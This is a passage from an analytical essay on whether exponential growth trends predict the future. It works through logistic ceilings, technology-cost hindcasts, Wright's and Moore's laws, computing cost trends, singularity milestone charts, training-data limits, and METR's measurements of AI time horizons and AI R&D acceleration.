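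The most likely outcome is a mixture. Suppose a quarter of the 4,258 additional mathematics papers in September 2026 were worth as much as a typical paper from the year before, and the rest were worth nothing. The number of papers would have risen by 108%, but their total value by only 27%. A 27% rise would still be a remarkable acceleration for a field whose output had been growing by 7% a year, but a forecaster who used the paper count to measure value would overestimate the growth fourfold.

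## How well past exponential trends predicted what came next

A forecaster who does not know what drives a trend can still check how often similar trends have continued, but the record is mixed. Forecasting is difficult partly because growth towards a ceiling looks exponential for a long time.

### How late a ceiling becomes visible

One can write the logistic curve as

N = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

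K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. The date t₀ is the inflection, when N reaches half of K and the yearly additions start to shrink. Well before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is tiny compared with the other term, so the curve almost coincides with the exponential

E = Ke^(r(t − t₀))

Substituting E into the logistic formula gives N = E/(1 + E/K), and rearranging gives

N = E(1 − N/K)

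A logistic curve lies below its own early exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling that it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling, it is 5% below the exponential. Data often scatter by 5% around their trend, so an analyst can easily miss a gap of that size.

The inflection comes when E equals K. When the quantity is at 5% of its ceiling, E is K/19, so it must grow 19-fold to reach the inflection, which takes 4.25 doubling times. The table shows the time left until the inflection at several stages, for a quantity that doubles as fast as the scientific literature and for one that doubles every four months.

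| Share of ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Doubling times until the inflection | At 17.3 years per doubling | At 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 | 115 years | 27 months |
| 5% | 5% | 4.25 | 73 years | 17 months |
| 10% | 10% | 3.2 | 55 years | 13 months |
| 20% | 20% | 2 | 35 years | 8 months |

Many data points help because random scatter averages out. But the analyst has to estimate the exponential from the same data, and a slightly lower growth rate closes much of the gap.

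An exponential forecast can also do well for a long time before it fails badly. The ratio of the forecast E to the actual value N is 1 + E/K, where K is the ceiling. A forecast that extends the exponential from 5% of the ceiling is still within a factor of two of the actual value at the inflection point, 4.25 doublings later. After another 4.25 doublings, it is 20 times the actual value.

### Papers, encyclopedia articles and internet traffic

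Price expected the growth of science to level off soon because the number of scientists was doubling every 10 to 15 years, much faster than the population, and at that pace everyone would eventually be a scientist. But the stock of publications has grown about 18-fold since 1960, by the estimates of Bornmann and colleagues. In 1960 it was therefore at most 5.6% of any ceiling, so Price could have learned almost nothing from the growth curve about when growth would slow. The supply of scientists is limited, but the limit was further away than he thought, because countries could employ a larger share of their people in research and more countries could build up research systems.

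Wikipedia's growth slowed much sooner than an exponential forecast would have implied. In *The Singularity is Not Near* (2009), Bongwon Suh and colleagues reported that it was already slowing. In *Growth Rates of Knowledge* (2022), Zhang fitted curves to monthly counts of English articles from 2001 to January 2022. He describes the growth before 2006 as cubic, meaning that the number of articles was proportional to the cube of the encyclopedia's age. A cubic curve nearly doubles in its fifth year (from 4³ = 64 to 5³ = 125), so it is easy to mistake for an exponential with a doubling time of about a year. Starting from Zhang's figure of 1.35 million articles in 2006, that exponential would have reached more than a billion articles ten years later, whereas his fitted curve gives about five million.

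Zhang suggests that early editors could fill the encyclopedia quickly from existing sources. If so, an outside input drove the fast phase until it ran out. But he did not measure how much the editors copied, and he based the division into two phases on the shape of the curve.

For the years after 2006, Zhang uses a curve in which yearly additions shrink slowly. It stayed within about 1% of the actual count from 2010 onwards, and he wrote that it could "confidently predict" future growth. His forecast was 6.98 million articles for January 2024 and 7.23 million for January 2025. English Wikipedia did not reach seven million until May 2025, about 16 months later than the curve implied. After little more than three years, the forecast was almost 5% too high, which is several times the error of the fit but still small compared with the exponential's error.

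A small research field shows the same kind of slowdown. Marwan (2025) counted papers that use recurrence plots, a graphical method for showing when a system returns to an earlier state, in *A bibliographic view on recurrence plots and recurrence quantification analyses*. The number of papers per year grew by about 25% a year until 2008, by 10% until 2019 and by 3% until 2024. Extending the 25% trend from just over 100 papers in 2008 would have given about 1,100 in 2019 and 3,400 in 2024, but the actual numbers were about 300 and 350.

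Marwan attributes the early growth to a series of new methods and the slower growth to the time needed to establish their mathematical basis rigorously. He finds the recent slowdown surprising, because machine learning researchers had just begun to use recurrence plots. The number of people publishing each year also levelled off after 2021, which fits the input-driven reading.

In the late 1990s, many people mistook a brief burst of internet growth for a general rule and claimed that traffic doubled every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko collected figures from network operators and found growth that fast only around 1995 and 1996. After that, traffic roughly doubled every year. Doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by 12.5 in a year and by almost 2,000 in three years, while doubling every year multiplies it by eight in three years. A company that built a network for the faster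 rate would have had about 250 times the capacity it needed after three years.

Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, is a similar case. In *The Total Growth of Open Source* (2008), Amit Deshpande and Dirk Riehle examined more than 5,000 projects and found that their total code doubled about every 14 months. Michael Dorner and colleagues later repeated the analysis with more years of data and found that the exponential growth had not continued.

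Exponential forecasts can also be too low. A forecast that extended arXiv's trend in mathematics from late 2025 would have missed the surge of 2026. But a list of cases cannot show how often such forecasts succeed, because people are more likely to write about the failures. Estimating the success rate requires applying the same method to many series and counting every result.

### Hindcasts of technology costs

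Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of different technologies. In a hindcast, the researcher picks a past year, makes a forecast from earlier data only and compares it with what happened. They model the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology gets cheaper. The term nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation s. Shocks are permanent in a random walk, so the forecaster starts again from the latest value, whereas in an ordinary straight-line fit, cost returns to the line after a shock.

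The forecast extends the average change of the past m years for another τ years. Two things can make it wrong. New shocks accumulate, and their variance after τ years is τs². The estimate of the drift is also uncertain, with variance s²/m. The forecaster multiplies that estimate by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the two gives

expected squared error = s²(τ + τ²/m)

The shocks cause most of the forecast error at short horizons, but the error in the drift causes more of it at long horizons. The table shows typical errors (one standard deviation) for s = 0.15, the value for solar panels. An entry of 2 means the actual cost could easily be half or twice the forecast. The last column includes a correction explained below.

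| Years ahead | 5 years of past data | 33 years of past data | 33 years, with correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on the five most recent yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks are correlated, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. With this correlation added, the formula matched the errors well. But the correlation needed was stronger than the average they found in the individual series, so some of the extra error may have another cause, such as changes in the trend.

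Using more past data made the forecasts better, up to 16 years of data, the most that could be tested with a reasonable number of technologies. If growth rates had changed often, old data would have made the forecasts worse, so this is good evidence that trends in technology costs persist. Beyond about 11 years, however, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, as one would expect if some technologies were approaching a limit.

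The selection of technologies makes the results look somewhat better than a real forecaster's would have been. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil and petrol. They judged this from the complete records, which a forecaster would not have had. Anyone who had extended an early fall in the cost of one of these 13 would have been wrong, and the test leaves out that error. About three-quarters of the remaining 53 series are chemicals and metals, and only four are computer hardware.

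Their forecast for solar panels shows how wide a sensible range can be. The price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980 and stood at $0.82 per watt in 2013. For 2030, their formula gives a median of about $0.15 and a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.20. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### When a trend in time is a by-product of production

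A trend in time may be the result of something else that also grows steadily. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that the cost of an aeroplane falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law is a power law,

c = ax^(−w)

where c is the cost of one unit, x is the number of units produced so far, and a and w are constants. It is often interpreted as learning from experience. By contrast, Moore's law in its general form states that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, whatever anyone produces.

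Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two laws can become impossible to tell apart. Suppose total production grows exponentially at rate g, so that x = x₀e^(gt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

c = ax₀^(−w)e^(−wgt)

Cost then falls exponentially at rate wg, although time is not a variable in Wright's law. For example, if each doubling of production cuts cost by 20% and production grows by 20% a year, cost falls by 5.7% a year.

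The laws make different predictions when production stops growing. Suppose the factories in this example keep making the same number of units every year. After 20 years, total production is 4.3 times its starting level, and Wright's law predicts a cost of 62% of the original value. Extending the old trend in time would give 31%. If production ended, Wright's law would predict no further fall in cost.

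Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, checked Sahal's argument with data on 62 technologies. Total production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured values of w were close to those Sahal's formula predicts from the trends in cost and production.

They also used hindcasts to compare Wright's law and Moore's law with other proposals. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law a close second. A law based on annual production, which represents economies of scale, did worse at short horizons. One that combined annual and total production did worse at long horizons, probably because its extra parameter made it fit chance variation in the past data. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws, so a forecaster gains more from knowing how regular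 a technology's progress has been than from choosing the best law.

The small lead of Wright's law matters less in practice than it appears to because, as Nagy and colleagues point out, the forecaster also has to predict production. The hindcasts in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) assume future production is known. Even with that advantage, Wright's law performed only slightly better than Moore's, and the two mostly erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

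Sahal's derivation also works in reverse. Suppose cost falls exponentially for reasons unrelated to production, and buyers respond to each 1% fall by buying 2% more. Production then grows exponentially at twice the rate at which cost falls, and the data follow Wright's law with w = 0.5, even though making more units taught nobody how to cut costs. Testing whether production drives cost or cost drives production would require technologies whose production fell sharply while research continued. Nagy and colleagues note that their database contains few significant declines in annual production.

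Chip density raises the same problem, because a forecaster who extends its trend implicitly assumes that research effort will keep growing as before.

### Faster-than-exponential growth in computing

Some long-run measures of computing have grown faster than exponentially. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) analysed six data series that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had compiled and considered roughly exponential. The series cover storage, data transmission and the speed of computation, with one series for performance and one for cost in each area. Five go back to the nineteenth century. The researchers used only record-setting values so that they did not have to track every device.

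They fitted a family of curves equivalent to

dy/dt = βy^(1 − λ)

where y is performance and β and λ are constants. This is Sandberg's equation with φ = 1 − λ, so growth is exponential if λ is zero and hyperbolic if λ is negative. For negative λ, the doubling time shortens by 0.69 × |λ| years every year. If λ is −0.1 and the doubling time is now five years, it reaches zero in about 72 years.

In all six series, λ was significantly below zero. That rules out a single exponential but does not establish a hyperbola. Two exponentials joined at a break scored better than the hyperbola for five of the six series on a measure that penalizes extra parameters. Kurzweil's double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola for four. The differences were too small to choose between these shapes, and the researchers warned that choosing one on fit alone is dangerous.

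The choice matters for forecasts because a hyperbola or a double exponential requires doubling times to keep shrinking, while growth after a single break stays at its new rate. Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, also found a major break, around the Second World War. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* describes an extension of Koh and Magee's series to 2014, in which computing power per dollar has grown about tenfold every five years since 1940. That steady doubling every year and a half fits a break much better than a continuing acceleration.

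Several measures then slowed. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, point out that Kurzweil's 2005 chart of processor clock speed used an industry projection for 2001 to 2016. Exponential growth in clock speed had ended in 2004, and actual speeds fell far short of the projection. They also found that the amount of memory and storage a dollar buys was growing more slowly. For hard disks, this was because floods in Thailand destroyed factories in 2011. Prices rose and then hardly fell for some time.

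Muehlhauser and Rieber also quote a textbook account of DRAM, the main working memory of computers. The capacity of a new DRAM chip quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998 to 2006, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. If the original trend had continued after 1998, a new chip in 2010 would have had 256 times the capacity of one in 1998, but it had only 32 times as much.

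Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, measured the cost of computation. They estimated separate trends for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in computers, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations in parallel and now handle much of the computation in AI. They label the results in their tables as percentages, but the numbers are slopes on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The table below converts them.

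| Processor | Period | Fall in cost per year | Halving time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 2000–2005 | 36% | 1.5 |
| CPU | 2005–2015 | 19% | 3.3 |
| CPU | 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 |
| GPU | 2006–2015 | 28% | 2.1 |
| GPU | 2015–2022 | 17% | 3.7 |

The CPU figures are averages of four benchmarks. On one of them, cost rose after 2015, perhaps because demand for that kind of computation grew and the pandemic disrupted supply. Excluding that benchmark, CPU costs fell by about 9% a year in the last period. Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown in computing to the mid-2010s, but in their own CPU estimates the rate of decline had already more than halved after 2005.

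If the CPU trend of 2000 to 2005 had continued for another 17 years, cost would have fallen 2,000-fold by 2022. It actually fell about tenfold. Buyers could switch to GPUs, as in the model of successive S-curves, which made up part of the difference. In the combined index that gives GPUs the fastest-growing share, cost fell about 30-fold. The replacement technology thus kept cost falling exponentially, but more slowly than before.

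More recent data on AI chips show faster progress again. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. It grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. A forecaster extrapolating from the first half of this series would have expected little improvement.

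A comparison over a longer period gives almost the same average. By Epoch AI's figures, a leading AI chip sold in 2025 was about 37 times as cost-effective as one from 2016, which is also growth of about 49% a year. Coyle and Hampton's GPU trend is slower, at 21% a year after 2015. The two are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI tracks the theoretical peak performance of specialised AI chips, while Coyle and Hampton include GPUs in general. Both trends are far slower than they would be if doubling times had kept shrinking. By Kurzweil's account, the doubling time had already fallen to one year by 2005, but Epoch AI's average for 2016 to 2025 is 1.7 years.

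The forum post *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* adds a 2023 graphics card to Kurzweil's chart and concludes that his trend has continued with essentially no slowdown since 1900. But a chart that covers more than a century is a poor test of whether computing has slowed in the past two decades. Nordhaus estimates that computer performance has improved between 1.7 trillion-fold and 76 trillion-fold since people calculated by hand. On a logarithmic axis that covers this improvement, a tenfold shortfall takes up less than a twelfth of the height and is easy to overlook.

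### Putting a range on an extrapolation

Fast-improving technologies are also less predictable. Across their 53 series, Farmer and Lafond found that the size of the yearly shocks rises with the rate of progress, approximately as

s = 0.02 + 0.76 × |μ|

Growth of 49% a year corresponds to a |μ| of 0.40, so a typical technology improving at that rate would have an s of about 0.32, twice the value for solar panels.

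This s gives a range around a forecast. Growth of 49% a year for ten years gives a 54-fold improvement. If the forecaster has 33 years of data and shocks are correlated as in the hindcasts, the typical error is a factor of 4.8, so the range runs from 11-fold to about 260-fold. Progress could easily be four years ahead of or behind the trend. With only five years of data, the typical error is about tenfold, and the range runs from about 5-fold to 540-fold. The actual result should fall outside such a range about a third of the time.

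The hindcasts support using this procedure to forecast the cost of a clearly defined product up to 20 years ahead. They do not test it on counts of papers or on technologies that do not exist yet. The ranges account for changes of trend only to the extent that they occurred in the sample, which is dominated by chemicals and may contain fewer such changes than computing does.

A good fit to past data supports a forecast much less than a good hindcast does. In one of the formulas that Nagy and colleagues tested, also by Nordhaus, both time and total production reduce cost. This formula fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and inconsistent that the researchers left it out of the final comparison.

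Even a successful hindcast does not show what causes a trend. Improvement depends on time in Moore's law and on production in Wright's law, yet the two predicted costs almost equally well. A government that wants to make solar panels cheaper needs to know which is right, because subsidising production would speed up progress only if production drives it.

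## Using growth trends to forecast transformative technology

A forecast of transformative technology from a growth curve depends on four claims: that the series will continue, that it measures what matters, that reaching a certain level will have the predicted effect, and that nothing else will limit that effect. The hindcasts of technology costs tested only the first. For example, someone might predict that machines will match human thinking once $1,000 buys a computer as fast as a brain. The price could fall on schedule and the prediction could still fail because nobody had written the necessary software. If a forecaster gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 41%.

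### Milestone charts and the year 2029

Kurzweil supports his forecast of a technological singularity around 2045 with a chart of milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. He plots the time between each milestone and the next, and on logarithmic scales the points fall close to a straight line. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, re-analysed the 27 milestones, which come from a list by the physicist Theodore Modis. He turned each gap into a rate (a gap of 100 years is a rate of 0.01 milestones a year) and found that the rates follow a hyperbola, although Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential:

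rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Here t is the calendar year, so the formula reaches infinity in 2029. It explains 99.9% of the variation in the rates. Korotayev then analysed a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had used none of Modis's sources. The resulting formula was almost the same, with a constant of 1.886, and reaches infinity in 2027. Korotayev concludes that simple mathematical laws have governed evolution on Earth for billions of years.

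How people choose milestones could produce the same result. Suppose a list has milestones 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago, each half as old as the one before. The gap after each milestone is half its age, so the rate is 2 divided by the age, which is a hyperbola with a constant of 2. Anyone who describes recent history in more detail than the distant past will produce a list roughly like this, whether or not change has sped up. Each of Modis's milestones is, on average, about 2.3 times as old as the next, and a list with exactly that spacing would have a constant of 1.8.

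The close fit is not surprising either. If the ratio between successive ages varies between 1.5 and 4, the rate multiplied by the age varies only between 3 and 1.3. On a chart covering eight powers of ten, such points lie almost on a straight line. The singular date depends on the last few milestones, because moving the date by 30 years changes its distance from an event 10,000 years ago by only 0.3%. Modis and Panov both compiled their lists shortly after 2000. Someone who had spaced milestones the same way in 1800 would have found a singularity in the early nineteenth century.

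Korotayev's formula implies four or five milestones between 2000 and 2026 that match the steam engine or the discovery of DNA's structure in importance. Modis has objected that about twenty years passed without one. Others might count smartphones, gene editing and AI, and the method has no rule for deciding which events qualify. In 2002, Modis fitted a logistic curve to his own milestones and concluded that the rate of change had already peaked. Korotayev thinks global evolution will probably begin to slow down after about 2029, and he does not expect technology to accelerate by many orders of magnitude around then.

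### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Many forecasts of a singularity rely on machines that improve themselves. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, which would lead to an intelligence explosion. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, disputes this on the grounds that growth fast and sustained enough to leave human intelligence far behind would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen needs correspondingly strong evidence.

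Thorstad gives several reasons to expect slower growth. Good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and computers need materials and energy. More computing power does not bring a proportional gain in performance. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has raised players' ratings only linearly. Thorstad finds that the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, who defend the hypothesis, do not provide enough evidence to overcome these objections. Chalmers's argument depends on each increase in intelligence bringing a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

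The chess example depends on the choice of scale. A lead of 400 rating points means odds of ten to one, so if a player's rating rises linearly, their odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Chess ratings therefore cannot show whether intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.

Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if the results of research also add researchers. Suppose AI systems do all AI research, and making them twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many of them. If the next doubling of efficiency requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, it takes 75% as long. If it requires three times as much work, it takes 150% as long. Progress accelerates if each doubling requires less than twice as much work as the one before. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the work per doubling grows by a factor of about 1.14 for chip density and eight for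 the productivity of the US economy, so AI progress would accelerate if AI research resembled the first and slow down if it resembled the second.

Thorstad's point about slow steps is harder to answer. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that once AI systems do all the research, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would make the automated workforce 100 times as large. If a tenth of the research had to wait for experiments that cannot run faster, Amdahl's formula implies that this workforce would speed up the whole process only about ninefold. A ninefold speedup could still transform technology, so Thorstad's point is stronger against unlimited growth than against a large but temporary burst.

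### A limited stock of human text

Training data may limit AI, and forecasters can estimate that limit in advance. Language models learn from text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They expected training datasets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032.

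The stock grows much more slowly than the datasets. If S is the stock, D is the size of the largest dataset, and s and d are their continuous growth rates, the time left is

years left = ln(S/D) / (d − s)

For a rough calculation, suppose the largest dataset had 15 trillion tokens in 2024, about as many as Meta used for its Llama 3 models. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year and the stock grows by 5%, the largest dataset matches the stock after 3.6 years. With a stock of 100 trillion tokens it takes 2.3 years, and with 1,000 trillion it takes 5.1. Tenfold uncertainty about the stock therefore changes the estimated date by less than three years.

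Running out of new text would not necessarily stop progress. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out by 2026. They later raised their estimate of the usable stock, partly because models can learn from the same text several times and carefully filtered web pages turned out to work well.

Developers also use synthetic data, which AI models generate. This works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Without such checks, models trained mainly on earlier models' output can become less accurate and less varied, although mixing in human text reduces the problem.

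Researchers disagree about how far data will limit AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites one researcher who attributes most progress in AI algorithms to better data, and others who find that better algorithms mainly let models learn more from the same data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data at Anthropic until late October 2026 and found no evidence of major limits on progress over the next 12 months, including limits from data. METR had changed its mind several times about possible limits and was not confident in this conclusion.

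### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the best-known trend in AI capabilities. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tests AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works.

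In its January update, METR (2026) gave three doubling times for this horizon, depending on the first year included. The table shows how long the horizon would take, at each doubling time, to grow from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours or a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Start of trend | Doubling time | From 16 hours to a working month | From 16 hours to a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
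| 2024 | 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 15 months | 30 months |
| 2019 | 196 days | 22 months | 45 months |

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. From 2024 onwards, METR's older set gave a doubling time of 109 days, and the new one gave 89 days. The 196-day trend combines results from both sets, because METR did not retest the oldest models. The horizon is least certain for long tasks. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

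METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new results, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The calculations in the table therefore start at the limit of reliable measurement. Estimates below that level are already very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months could be a statistical artefact.

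METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects a logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, but a logistic curve would also show little slowing while its ceiling was still several doublings away.

Equal steps in human time are also not equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easy range mainly in 2024, which probably makes the 89-day trend look faster than it would if equal steps were equally hard. But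 the easy range cannot explain the later growth from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, a doubling about every 113 days.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

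These weaknesses matter for forecasts about work in general because most jobs do not consist of clearly specified tasks that a program can score. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If the horizon for some kind of work is a hundredth of that for software but doubles equally fast, it is 6.6 doublings behind, which is 1.6 years at 89 days per doubling and 3.6 years at 196 days.

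### An index without natural units

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many AI tests into one number. It has a wider range than any single test, but its points have no meaning outside the index, whereas METR's hours at least refer to human work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model) grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), or about 15 points for each tenfold increase.

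If a developer increases compute by the same percentage every year, the index therefore rises by the same number of points each year, which is linear growth. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the index, which makes the same progress exponential, and they acknowledge that this is a choice of scale. So a claim that AI capabilities are growing exponentially, or accelerating, has little meaning if it rests on the index alone.

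### Whether AI research is beginning to drive itself

AI progress becomes more self-driven if better AI systems speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, although Infobae reports that the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

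The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Infobae reports METR's best guess that the use of AI explains about 80% of the acceleration.

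METR's estimate depends on how it analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods and only 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR also acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot fully examine the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

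Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), describes Anthropic's threshold for concern as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. After METR's assessment, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

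Even a confirmed doubling of the pace would not show that AI progress now sustains itself. In the semi-endogenous model, a one-time improvement in researchers' tools also speeds up progress, but only for a while. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether capabilities would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. Their condition is

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

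The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a model of the same quality needs half the training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. They use 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on capability, because better algorithms and more compute should raise the capability index (ECI) equally. The effect of capability on research must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point must increase research effort by more than about 15%.

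To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. They conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be strengthening.

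That conclusion depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, which is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% per point, which is below their estimate of 9%.

The productivity figure is equally uncertain. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The 15% threshold requires almost exactly that increase over 16 points, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Research as a whole also speeds up less than employees do, because experiments need computing power. If employees account for a constant third of research inputs, making them 12 times as productive increases total research effort only 2.3-fold, or about 5% per point.

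OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, asked its researchers a more concrete question. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep AI coding agents for three months. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff does as much as a full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is also an opinion survey, from a different company, but the resulting estimate is far below 12.

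Laboratories also measure how much research AI does by itself. Between March and October, OpenAI's estimate of how often agents complete two-to-four-hour research tasks without help rose from 23% to 46%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These figures show that AI is doing more of the work, but not how much sooner the next model will arrive. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly argues that current tests do not identify how better research ability affects the productivity of later AI development.

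AI's uneven abilities could also limit the acceleration to what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the cost of that process to almost nothing, the total cost falls by no more than half. Progress then slows again unless AI can also improve the other process.

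### Fast and slow readings of the same figures

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, TheZvi takes METR's assessment as confirmation that AI progress is accelerating. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he also considers that the estimates may be wrong or progress may hit a bottleneck. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such extrapolations greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research tasks. He finds that OpenAI's internal figures at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts he examines predicted.

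OpenAI's figures can support either view. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Suppose success falls with the logarithm of task length along a logistic curve, as in METR's method. The success rates for the two groups of tasks then imply these horizons:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
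| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These estimates are rough, especially for the 80% horizon, because they come from fitting a curve to only two points and extending it far beyond the data. The 50% horizon is several times shorter than on METR's tasks but doubles about as fast, which supports a forecast of fast progress with a delay. The 80% horizon hardly changes, which supports Naam's view. The figures could understate progress if researchers gave agents harder tasks as the agents improved.

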